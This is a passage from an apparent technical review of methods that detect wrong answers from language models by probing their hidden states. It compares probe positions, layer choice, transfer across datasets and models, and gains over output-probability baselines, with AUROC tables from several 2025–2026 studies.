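| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last generated token | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last generated token to the answer token raises the AUROC by 0.14. The best logit score on that dataset has an AUROC of 0.75 when computed over the answer tokens, but only 0.63 over the whole text. Much of the improvement for both methods therefore comes from using the answer tokens. The probe also doesn't always outperform logit scores. With base Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the answer tokens has an AUROC of 0.85, and the probe has 0.84.

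Orgad and colleagues applied the probe at every position and found a strong signal right after the question. The signal weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose slightly again near the end. This pattern appeared in nearly all of their datasets and models. The early signal fits the idea that a probe can recognize questions the model tends to get wrong, while the peak at the answer depends on the answer itself.

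Finding the answer token is harder in practice than in the experiment because there is no reference answer to search for. For open questions, the researchers first searched the output for the reference answer and, if that failed, asked Mistral 7B Instruct to extract the answer. They therefore often used different procedures for correct and incorrect answers. If a reference typically ends on "Hartford" and an extracted answer on "Hartford, Vermont", the token's position could partly reveal whether the answer is correct. In a separate test on 1,000 TriviaQA answers per model, each model extracted valid answers from 95 to 99% of its own outputs. This shows that extraction without a reference is feasible, but not how it affects the probe's AUROC.

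Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, read the hidden state at the end of the first sentence, assuming that models usually give the answer there. This rule needs neither a reference nor a second model. Across five question-answering datasets, it raised the average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

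The difference comes from how the two models end their answers. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, while Llama often ran on to the 30-token limit. When asked where in Missouri a radio station was, Llama named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until it reached the limit. A hidden state from the middle of that repetition is a poor summary of the answer. The rule also raised Llama's average for predictive entropy by 0.18 and for EigenScore by 0.23, so it mostly corrects a problem that overlong outputs cause for any detector.

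#### Repeated mistakes

A probe that could detect the errors a model repeats in every sample would be valuable. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognize each pattern from the hidden state for a single answer. The probes easily identified questions with more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer. These scores measure how well a probe recognizes the category, not how well it tells a confident wrong answer from a confident right one, but they give little reason to expect hidden states to reveal repeated errors.

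The paper's title comes from another experiment, in which the probe chose among the 30 samples. For some types of question, this improved Mistral's accuracy by 30 to 40 points over its usual answer. The researchers infer that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. The gain shows that the hidden states help to separate right from wrong candidates. But the probe also learned from thousands of labelled answers, which the model did not have when it generated its answers, so some of the knowledge may come from the labels.

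### Choosing a layer

The final layer is rarely, if ever, the best one to probe. Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on every layer of several Llama and Mistral models and found that an intermediate layer was consistently best, though its position varied. Lee and colleagues got their best results from layers 14, 16 and 18 in models with 28 to 32 layers. Azaria and Mitchell had already seen this pattern in 2023, when they compared the last layer of a 32-layer model with layers 16, 20, 24 and 28.

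The best layer is sometimes close to the end. Mrykhin and Malykh report that, when the hidden state is taken after the answer, the median best layer over three datasets is 19 of 28 for Qwen3 0.6B, 25 of 36 for the 8B model and 57 of 64 for the 32B model. On the medical questions, the median best layer was three layers from the end. A rule such as "use the middle layer" can therefore also miss the best layer.

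The loss in performance from using a very late layer is easier to estimate than the loss from using the final one. On three of Wang and colleagues' datasets, one selection rule often chose very late layers, and its AUROCs were 0.04 to 0.10 below those of their best rule. In Lee and colleagues' tests with supplied answers, the middle layer scored only 0.011 below the best one. For someone who cannot compare layers, a layer near the middle is therefore probably a safer choice than one at the end.

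A plausible reason is that later layers can discard information that no longer affects the next token. After a finished answer, that token is usually a full stop or the start of another clause, whether or not the answer is right.

#### Choosing it automatically

One way to choose a layer is to train a probe on each and keep the probe with the lowest validation loss. Wang and colleagues propose choosing the layer before training any probe, using the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the states at a layer. They estimate it from the distances between each state and its two nearest neighbours. If the dimension is *d*, the logarithm of the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller averages 1/*d*, so an average of 0.05 indicates about 20 dimensions.

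This dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again near the output, where the peak is often higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects the surface form of the next word. Their rule chooses the layer at the first peak, skipping any peak after which the dimension keeps rising for the next seven layers (three in the smallest model). Choosing the layer this way requires no labels, but training the probe still does.

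| Average AUROC | Lowest validation loss | First peak |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Questions, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.591 | 0.608 |
| Summaries, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.712 | 0.771 |

The new rule barely improves on the obvious one for questions. It takes about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, compared with 30 for the obvious rule, but this saving is negligible next to the time needed to generate and label 10,000 answers. The improvement in results is larger for summaries, especially with Mistral.

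Lee and colleagues rank the layers by cross-validation, train a probe on each of the top five and average the five predictions. This gave an average AUROC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the single layer that performed best on the test data, and it does not require knowing that layer in advance. Averaging probes from all layers gave 0.944, so adding weak layers slightly reduces performance.

### Before the answer, after it and along the way

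A probe on the last token of the question can predict an error before the model writes anything. The system can then decline to answer, look up documents or pass the question to a stronger model. But as in the Paris example, such a probe must give the same score whether the model goes on to write "Paris" or "Lyon".

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, argue that the usual labels, which record whether the model's greedy answer is correct, don't suit predicting hallucinations before generation. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples and its greedy answer is correct, the label is "correct" although the risk of error is 40%. They instead sample ten answers at temperature 1 and train the probe to predict the share of wrong ones. This share has a standard error of up to 0.16 but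 equals the true error rate on average, whereas the label from one greedy answer can be off by nearly 1.

The experiments covered five models of up to 9 billion parameters. On SQuAD, the new labels raised the AUROC for every model, by between 0.005 (Qwen3.5 9B) and 0.048 (Gemma 4 E2B). On HotpotQA, the gain ranged from 0 to 0.054. Probes that read the finished answer showed no consistent gain, which makes sense because the answer and its label are already fixed by then.

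When answers are short, classifiers applied to the hidden state before generation detect unreliable outputs almost as well as those applied afterwards. The best AUROC before generation was on average 4.3% below the best one afterwards on SQuAD, and 6.6% below on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts. For one model, the gap on HotpotQA was 19%. More of the risk of error seems to arise during generation when an answer takes more steps to reach.

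#### Semantic entropy probes

Correctness labels require a reference answer for every training question. Semantic entropy probes, introduced by Jannik Kossen and colleagues in 2024, avoid this requirement by learning to predict how much a model's sampled answers would differ in meaning. The samples are needed only for training, after which the probe makes its estimate from a single hidden state. According to Miftakhova and Zaytsev, these probes also work before the model generates an answer, though less accurately.

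Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the mistakes that a model makes every time. A probe trained on correctness may miss them too, but its training labels mark them as errors.

#### Long texts and warnings during generation

A single correctness label can suit a trivia answer, but not a biography, which makes many claims. If a text makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. Readers also couldn't tell from a single score which claims to check. In 2025, Han and colleagues therefore applied linear probes to individual claims within longer responses.

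Also in 2025, Obeso and colleagues tested linear probes on a still smaller unit, entities such as the names in a text, while the model is writing. Mrykhin and Malykh report that Obeso's group also trained LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights, to improve detection. Because an adapter changes the model's hidden states, it can also change the text, so the training included a term that kept the model's output close to the original.

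Running a linear probe at every token adds very little computation. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe performs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters performs about two million times as many. But frequent testing leads to more false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of correct names, and the errors are independent, a correct text with 50 names will trigger at least one warning about 39% of the time. The AUROC for single names doesn't measure how often this happens, so a test of a live detector should also measure how many correct texts it interrupts.

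### Answers from misleading context

A false passage in the prompt can lead a model to a wrong answer that is consistent with the passage. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) studied this with Fanar1-9b (a model focused on Arabic), Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible falsehoods. Each model answered every question 15 times without a passage, with the original passage and with the false one.

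Correct passages moved most questions towards consistently right answers, and false ones moved them towards consistently wrong answers. When a model mostly answered a question correctly on its own but mostly got it wrong after reading the false passage, its uncertainty stayed low. An entropy threshold would therefore be of little help in detecting these errors, as with other copied text.

Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty from the size of the *K* largest logits, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, rather than from probabilities. One of their two measures is

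*U* = *K* / Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ + 1)

*U* treats large logits as strong evidence. With logits of 20 and 18 and *K* = 2, *U* is 2/40 = 0.05. Adding 20 to every logit cuts *U* to 0.025, although the softmax probabilities don't change. The measure therefore assumes that the absolute level of the logits is informative, which training on next-token probabilities doesn't ensure.

Zhou and colleagues select the most uncertain tokens in an answer, combine their hidden states into one vector and train a classifier on it. This method doesn't need a separate step to locate the exact answer. They report that the classifiers consistently outperformed the uncertainty scores used directly, and that selecting uncertain tokens worked best.

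The correct passages came from the datasets, while a language model rewrote the false ones. A probe trained on answers from both could therefore learn to recognize rewritten passages. That would predict errors in this experiment, but not in a system whose documents are wrong for other reasons. To test for this, the same model could rewrite the correct passages without changing their facts.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

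A probe is most useful if it keeps working on questions unlike its training data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Because a signal can reverse between datasets, they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so that 0.4 became 0.6. Even a probe without any signal will therefore usually score slightly above 0.5, so the fact that most AUROCs were above 0.5 is not by itself evidence of a general signal for truth.

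Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUROC of the best logit score, which needs no training, from the AUROC of the transferred probes, and little remained. The probes rarely beat the logit score unless the two tasks needed similar skills, as the various factual questions do, or the pronoun and inference tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one.

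Probes also transfer poorly between datasets on newer models. With Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on each pair of their three datasets and tested it on the remaining one. The AUROCs were 0.549 on trivia, 0.568 on school mathematics and 0.512 on medical questions. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, also write that probes that read a single pass often degrade sharply in a new domain, and criticize them for treating the answer in isolation from the question.

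Lee and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why probes fail to transfer between datasets. For each dataset, they subtracted the average hidden state for correct answers from the average for wrong ones. The resulting vectors were nearly at right angles between datasets, so measuring position along one gives almost no information about position along another. They also mention a 2026 method for which Bhatnagar and colleagues report transfer between datasets on freely generated answers, so the failure may not be inevitable.

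Transfer between models works much better. On TriviaQA, Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on several models' own answers and then tested each detector on the other models' answers. A detector generally did best on answers from its own model. But whichever model generated the answers, the best detector was usually the one built on the largest model, Qwen3 32B. Someone without access to a closed model's hidden states could therefore run its answers through a strong open model and apply a detector to the open model's hidden states.

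If a larger model reading a smaller model's output detects errors better than the smaller model's own states do, the signal can't come entirely from the smaller model's internal uncertainty. Part of it must come from what the larger model has learned about the subject. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) also uses a separate model to read the text. Its linear probe on Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters detected text that contradicts the supplied context, beating the baselines by 5 to 27 points. Pushing a generating model's states along the probe's direction also changed how often that model hallucinated, which is better evidence than correlation alone that the direction affects what the model writes.

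### Linear and more complex probes

Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression with twelve alternatives designed to isolate particular geometric properties, and none did better. The table gives average AUROCs for some of their classifiers, all measured on supplied answers.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two averages only | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
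| CLAP, with learned attention across layers | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, middle layer | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.952 |
| Average of five logistic regressions | 0.954 |

The first row uses only the direction from the average correct state to the average wrong one. A linear probe can do better by cancelling noise that entries share. Suppose a state has two entries and an error raises the first by 1, but both contain the same random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The averages differ only in the first entry, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.64. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and separates correct from wrong states perfectly. A standard method that corrects for such shared variation reached 0.920. It closed 73% of the gap between the first row and the best single probe while using a linear boundary between right and wrong answers.

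The paper argues less convincingly that the direction between the two groups' averages is essential, because detection fell to 0.499 when the researchers removed it. Removing this direction makes the two averages equal. The loss of a logistic regression is then lowest with all weights at zero, so it gives every answer the same score. A linear probe would therefore fall to chance on any dataset, even if other structure remained that a more complex classifier could use.

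Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to supplied answers, and results on generated answers are less favourable to the plain linear probe. They cite work from 2025 in which small neural networks beat linear probes at detecting errors token by token in free text. Miftakhova and Zaytsev replaced the average over the prompt with a learned weighting, in which token *j* has a weight proportional to exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ) for a trained vector *q*. This raised the AUROC of predictions made before generation by up to 0.23. However, their linear baseline averaged last-layer states over the whole prompt, which diluted the few informative words, and the last layer may also have been a poor choice.

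Mrykhin and Malykh keep a linear classifier but change the hidden states it receives. They insert a few artificial tokens into the language model's input, usually about five at the start, and train these tokens' vectors along with the classifier while keeping the model's weights fixed.

| AUROC | Linear, 8B | With trained tokens, 8B | Linear, 32B | With trained tokens, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
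| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.755 | 0.868 |
| School mathematics | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.704 | 0.783 |
| Medical questions | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

With the smallest model included, the trained tokens gave a reliable improvement in eight of nine combinations. Even when this version read only the question, it beat a plain probe that read the finished answer in eight of the nine. It still transferred poorly to an unseen dataset, with AUROCs between 0.516 and 0.625.

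Some of the gain from trained tokens may come from a weak baseline. The plain probes did slightly worse on TriviaQA as the models grew, from 0.766 for the smallest to 0.755 for the largest. Over the same range, the size of the state rose from 1,024 to 5,120 numbers while the number of training answers stayed at 10,000, so the decline is consistent with overfitting. Mrykhin and Malykh used the software's default penalty on large weights, nominally a thousand times weaker than the one Lee and colleagues chose. In Lee and colleagues' tests, adding the strong penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952. That increase is much smaller than the largest gains from trained tokens, so a better penalty probably wouldn't close the gap, but the comparison should include one.

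The trained tokens also make the probe less convenient. Training them took about 85 minutes on one large GPU for TriviaQA with the 8B model, and about 27 hours for school mathematics with the 32B model, whereas fitting a logistic regression to stored states takes seconds. The extra tokens change every state that follows them, so the probe can't use the states recorded during normal generation, and each finished answer needs another pass through the model.

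## What hidden states add to the output probabilities

A team that already logs token probabilities, and perhaps samples a few extra answers, has a working error detector before it records a single hidden state. A probe is of little use to that team if it flags the same answers. The probe's own AUROC can't settle this. The direct test is to build the best possible detector from output information, add the hidden states, and measure both versions on the same held-out questions:

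gain = AUROC(outputs + hidden states) − AUROC(outputs)

How much a hidden-state probe adds to an output score depends on how correlated their noise is. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.80, with normally distributed noise. If the noise is independent, the best combination of the two has an AUROC of 0.88. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the best combination reaches only 0.81.

Comparing a trained hidden-state probe with entropy, which needs no labels, exaggerates what the hidden states add, because part of the probe's advantage comes from training on labels. The method of combining signals can also distort the comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes compressing 24,576 hidden-state values and a handful of output features together before training a classifier. In one dataset, the output features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the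 combined detector behaved like the hidden-state probe alone.

The final hidden state and the complete next-token distribution contain nearly the same information. Therefore, if adding hidden states improves detection, either the output scores summarized the distribution poorly or an earlier layer contained additional information.

### Identifier recall and multiple choice

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this gain on cybersecurity questions with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the recall task, the models were given the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier from a public catalogue. An answer counted as an error only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real but wrong identifier counted as correct. Qwen made errors in 8% of its answers and Llama in 4%. In the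 multiple-choice task, the models picked one of four options and were wrong 18 to 19% of the time.

The baseline includes much more than next-token probabilities. It has five blocks of information:

- the identifier or letter the model gave
- the length and format of the answer (for multiple choice, of the options)
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities, entropy and agreement between samples, plus the model's stated confidence in the recall task
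- the prompt

A logistic regression turns each block into one score, and a second regression combines the five scores. To measure the gain from hidden states, the researchers added a sixth score to the second regression, taken from a probe on the hidden state at 70% of the network's depth. They kept all answers to the same prompt on the same side of the split.

| AUROC | Outputs | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
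|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

On recall, the probe adds almost nothing, although its own AUROC is high, at 0.94. A classifier given only the identifier reaches 0.983 for Qwen, possibly because it can memorize which identifiers are invented. Qwen's answers contained more than 10,000 mentions of identifiers but only 870 distinct ones. A better way of reading the hidden states raised the probe's own AUROC to 0.978, but the gain from adding the probe rose only to 0.0043.

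Li and colleagues could not test the detectors on entirely new identifiers, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the records. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five blocks and used each block in turn as the test set. The baseline's AUROC fell to 0.809, and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.029. The labels and hidden states also changed in this test, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that recurring identifiers are a large part of why the earlier gain was so small.

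On multiple choice, by contrast, the chosen letter and the text blocks barely predict Qwen's errors, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58. The block with probabilities and sampling reaches 0.826 alone, almost exactly the same as the probe. Two independent detectors this accurate would reach about 0.91 together, but the full combination reaches only 0.849, so the probe and this block mostly detect the same errors.

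Llama's gain was larger partly because the baseline left out its explanations. Qwen usually returned a single letter, but Llama wrote an explanation with a median length of 886 characters, and the original text block contained only the option it had chosen. Adding the full response reduced Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039 and barely changed Qwen's.

Removing the probabilities and sampling features had a much larger effect in the other direction, raising the gain on multiple choice to 0.257 for Qwen and 0.222 for Llama. But the resulting detectors were worse than before, with AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.782. Reporting only the gain would therefore have made the weaker detectors look better.

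Li and colleagues also planned to measure the gain at different levels of confidence. A fault in the recorded log-probabilities made that analysis uninterpretable, so they stopped it.

### Confident errors about company filings

Wang's experiments on FinQA do separate answers by confidence. Their output baseline is a trained classifier that combines three scores from token log-probabilities with P(True). It is narrower because it includes neither text features nor agreement between samples. Over all answers, adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.794 for Qwen3 8B, from 0.749 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.724 to 0.796 for Gemma 2 9B.

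The next table covers only the questions on which all eight resamples gave the same answer as the original.

| FinQA, unanimous answers | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,137 | 329 | 861 |
| Share of all the model's errors | 62% | 13% | 44% |
| AUROC, best single output score | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| AUROC, four output scores combined | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
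| AUROC, probe before the answer | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| AUROC, probe on the answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

The probe on the answer outperforms the best single output score by 0.13 to 0.15 and the trained combination by 0.11 to 0.16, with intervals that exclude zero. Among the other answers, its lead over the combination is only 0.02 to 0.07. These figures compare separate detectors, so they don't directly measure what the probe adds to the output scores. But with enough training data, a detector that uses both the hidden state and the output scores should do at least as well as the probe, because it can ignore the output scores.

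Agreement between samples is the same for every answer in the unanimous group, so adding it to the baseline wouldn't help there. A classifier that takes the text as input might help, but the experiment doesn't include one.

The probe that reads the last token of the prompt recovers most of the advantage. Probing after the answer instead adds about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and nothing measurable for Llama, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 when all FinQA and TAT-QA answers are included. The gain is probably smaller because when a model gives the same answer every time, the question practically determines the answer, so reading the answer reveals little more.

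#### Which errors the probe finds

FinQA comes with a worked solution for each question. Wang used these solutions to sort the unanimous errors by type, then measured how well each detector separated each type from unanimous correct answers. The ranges cover the three models, except that those for scale errors and refusals leave out Llama, which made too few of them to measure.

| Type of error | Share | Probe | Output scores combined |
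|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (right figures, wrong operation or arithmetic) | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection (a needed figure is missing from the reasoning) | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign (right size, wrong sign) | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Scale (off by a power of ten) | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Refusal to answer | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The probe helps most with computation and sign errors, where the output scores often perform close to chance. It has no consistent advantage on scale errors, and both methods detect refusals easily. Removing refusals changes the probe's lead over the best single score by only about 0.01, so they don't explain that lead.

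#### With reviewers for a fifth of the answers

Qwen gets about 300 of every 1,000 FinQA questions wrong. A reviewer who checked 200 answers at random would find about 60 of these errors. Checking the 200 most suspect answers instead would turn up about 114 errors if the combined output scores were used to rank the answers, and about 135 if the probe were used. For Gemma, the reviewer would find 44% of the errors with the probe and 38% with the output scores. For Llama, theуwould find 38% with either method.

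The difference is larger for unanimous errors. At the same review budget, the probe catches 40% of them for Qwen, 26% for Llama and 33% for Gemma, while the combined output scores catch 25%, 11% and 22%. Random review would catch 20%, so Llama's output scores do worse than chance here. Reviewers who follow them spend their time on visibly uncertain answers instead.

#### TAT-QA and transfer

The same experiment on TAT-QA, which has shorter questions about tables in annual reports, is inconclusive. Each model made only 44 to 74 unanimous errors. The probe beat the best single output score by 0.06 to 0.12, but two of the three intervals include zero. Over all answers, adding the probe to the output scores gained 0.010 to 0.023. Among answers that weren't unanimous, the output scores did better than the probe for all three models.

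The probes' AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when they were trained on one of the two datasets and tested on the other. In these tests they usually did worse than the output scores. Orgad and colleagues had found the same weakness in transferred probes. So for financial questions, the probe's advantage depends on having labelled answers to the same kind of question.

### The last layer and the full distribution

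Wang also trained a probe at every layer on FinQA. With hidden states averaged over the answer, the AUROC rises from 0.67–0.70 at the input embeddings to 0.76–0.79 about two thirds of the way through the network, then stays level until the final layer. For Llama, it peaks earlier, near the middle, but is only 0.013 lower at a layer two thirds of the way through.

If a probe at the last layer performs as well as one at a lower layer, most of its lead must come from information that is in the output distribution but is lost when four numbers summarize it. A linear classifier on the log-probabilities of thousands of tokens, averaged over the answer, might do about as well as the probe, but Wang didn't test one.

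The plateau doesn't appear everywhere. Tong and colleagues trained their detector, HaluNet, on every layer of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. For both models on all three question-answering datasets, the middle third of the layers had a higher average AUROC than the last third, by 0.014 to 0.041. In these tests, the best hidden states seem to contain information that is harder to extract from the last layers.

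### Log-probability, entropy and hidden states in one detector

HaluNet scores a single answer using its token log-probabilities, entropies and middle-layer hidden states. It averages the log-probabilities and the entropies separately over the answer and feeds each average through a small network. Another network combines each token's hidden state with those of its neighbours and then averages the results. HaluNet combines the three outputs into a final score using learned weights.

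The table compares HaluNet with mean entropy, which needs no training, and with a logistic regression trained on the same three signals.

| AUROC | Entropy, Llama | Logistic, Llama | HaluNet, Llama | Entropy, Qwen | Logistic, Qwen | HaluNet, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with passage | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.839 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.781 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.723 | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.719 | 0.796 | 0.856 |
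| SQuAD, question only | 0.710 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.755 |
| TriviaQA, question only | 0.711 | 0.900 | 0.922 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.894 |
| Natural Questions, question only | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.700 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

Without a passage, the logistic regression achieves most of the improvement over entropy, and the larger network adds at most 0.05. With a passage, the larger network adds 0.04 to 0.09. On 284 human-labeled answers, HaluNet reached 0.874, the logistic regression 0.835 and entropy 0.737.

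None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the hidden states, because entropy uses neither hidden states nor training. In ablations, Tong and colleagues tested that effect more directly by training versions of HaluNet on subsets of the signals. The detector had some success with log-probability and entropy alone, but versions with hidden states were consistently better. Adding log-probability or entropy to the hidden states often improved detection further.

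This comparison uses only two averages per answer from the output, far less output information than Li and colleagues' baseline uses. HaluNet also had no access to repeated samples. SelfCheckGPT, which does use them, reached 0.825 for Qwen on SQuAD questions without the passage, compared with HaluNet's 0.755.

HaluNet transferred better than Wang's probes did. Training on one dataset and testing on another lowered its score by at most 0.08, and in one case not at all. Training on all three datasets gave better results than training on the target alone in five of six cases. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, which probably makes transfer easier.

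### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe that only detects hard questions can't help choose between two answers to the same question. Kirin tried to separate detecting hard questions from detecting wrong answers in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, so a probe can read each layer once per loop.

Kirin used synthetic logic puzzles and cut each answer after 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Its probe read hidden states from three layers on all four loops, including the state at the end of each loop, averaged over the prompt and those 48 tokens. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same tokens.

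Much of that difference disappeared on a second set of 1,164 puzzles, once the baseline included simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline's AUROC was 0.681, the probe's was 0.683, and both together reached 0.734. The gain over the baseline was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero. With only log-probabilities in the baseline, the gain on these puzzles was 0.153, although the signals were also combined differently.

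To control for difficulty, Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline and 50% for guessing. So the hidden states contain some information about the particular answer, not only about the puzzle's difficulty.

The visible text also contains much of this information. A simple classifier based on word and character frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs, and a fine-tuned language model did so in 72%. A later check suggests that these detectors may be picking up how early an answer states its conclusion. In most pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. Over all the puzzles, the probe was right in 76% of such pairs and in 52% of the others.

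The result held on both sets of logic puzzles, but Kirin didn't establish it elsewhere. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on school mathematics and 57% on another version of the model. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

### Controls

An AUROC of 0.5 can be too low a baseline for a probe. Wang trained the same kind of probe on states from a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights and still got 0.625 on 800 FinQA questions. Random layers give different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which kinds of questions and answers tend to go wrong. The probe on the trained model scored 0.786, which is 0.29 above 0.5 but only about 0.16 above this control. Wang's control with shuffled labels scored near 0.5 and didn't reveal the problem, because shuffling also destroys the link between surface features and errors.

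Related questions can leak information from the training set to the test set. TAT-QA has 1,138 questions about 278 documents, so a random split puts questions about the same document in both sets. Wang found that this raised the AUROC by up to 0.03, about as much as the hidden states added to Li and colleagues' baseline for Qwen on multiple-choice questions. Kirin reports a similar leak in earlier work, where a random split divided examples from the same item between the two sets.

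How a benchmark supplies its answers can matter even more. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put prewritten answers into the prompt. A control that used no language model, only the word similarity between the wrong answer and the reference answer, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three of these datasets. The paper concludes that a detector with a similar score on them may only be recognizing differences in phrasing.

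The warning is sound, but the control uses the reference answer, which no detector has in practice. The control shows that right and wrong answers differ in wording, but not that a classifier could tell them apart from the text alone. A classifier trained on the answers without the references, like the text readers that Kirin used, would be a fairer test.

The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, don't have answers embedded in the prompt. On HaluBench, two supervised probes reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while the methods that need no labels were near chance. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth unsolved for detectors that use hidden states, but they tested on only a fifth of their 500 answers, with about 31 in the smaller class. At that size, an AUROC near 0.5 has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.12, so the test could easily miss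 a modest signal. HALT, which trained on far more answers, reached 0.71 on RAGTruth from log-probabilities alone.

### Why the gains differ

Absolute gains in AUROC make the studies look more contradictory than they are, because a baseline of 0.99 leaves almost no room for improvement. The table therefore shows the relative reduction in ranking errors when hidden states are added. A ranking error is a pair of one wrong and one right answer that the detector puts in the wrong order, and the share of such pairs is one minus the AUROC.

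| Task | Output baseline | Gain | Misordered pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen (Li and colleagues) | Probabilities, samples, text | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama | The same | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | The same | 0.029 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama | The same, with full response | 0.039 | 17% |
| FinQA, three models (Wang) | Log-probabilities, P(True) | 0.043–0.089 | 17–30% |
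| TAT-QA, three models | The same | 0.010–0.023 | 3–10% |
| Logic puzzles, second set (Kirin) | Log-probabilities, question facts | 0.053 | 17% |

On this scale, the gain on recall is no longer much smaller than the gain on multiple choice. These percentages are rough. The interval for Qwen on recall runs from about 5% to 25%, and the logic result may be zero.

The gains are largest on FinQA, where the baseline has no text features. The control with random weights shows that the probe can use the wording of the question and answer, so some of its gain might disappear if the baseline could use the wording too. But TAT-QA has the same baseline and the smallest gains, so the baseline can't fully explain FinQA's larger gains. The amount of training data is another likely factor, because a probe with about 4,000 weights had about 4,900 training answers on FinQA and only about 900 on TAT-QA.

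Hidden states are also more useful relative to resampling when the model repeats its errors. On FinQA, Llama repeats only 13% of its errors in all eight resamples, so agreement among the resamples has an AUROC of 0.820, better than the probe combined with the output scores. Qwen repeats 62% of its errors in all eight, and agreement reaches only 0.651, compared with 0.794 for the probe combined with the output scores.

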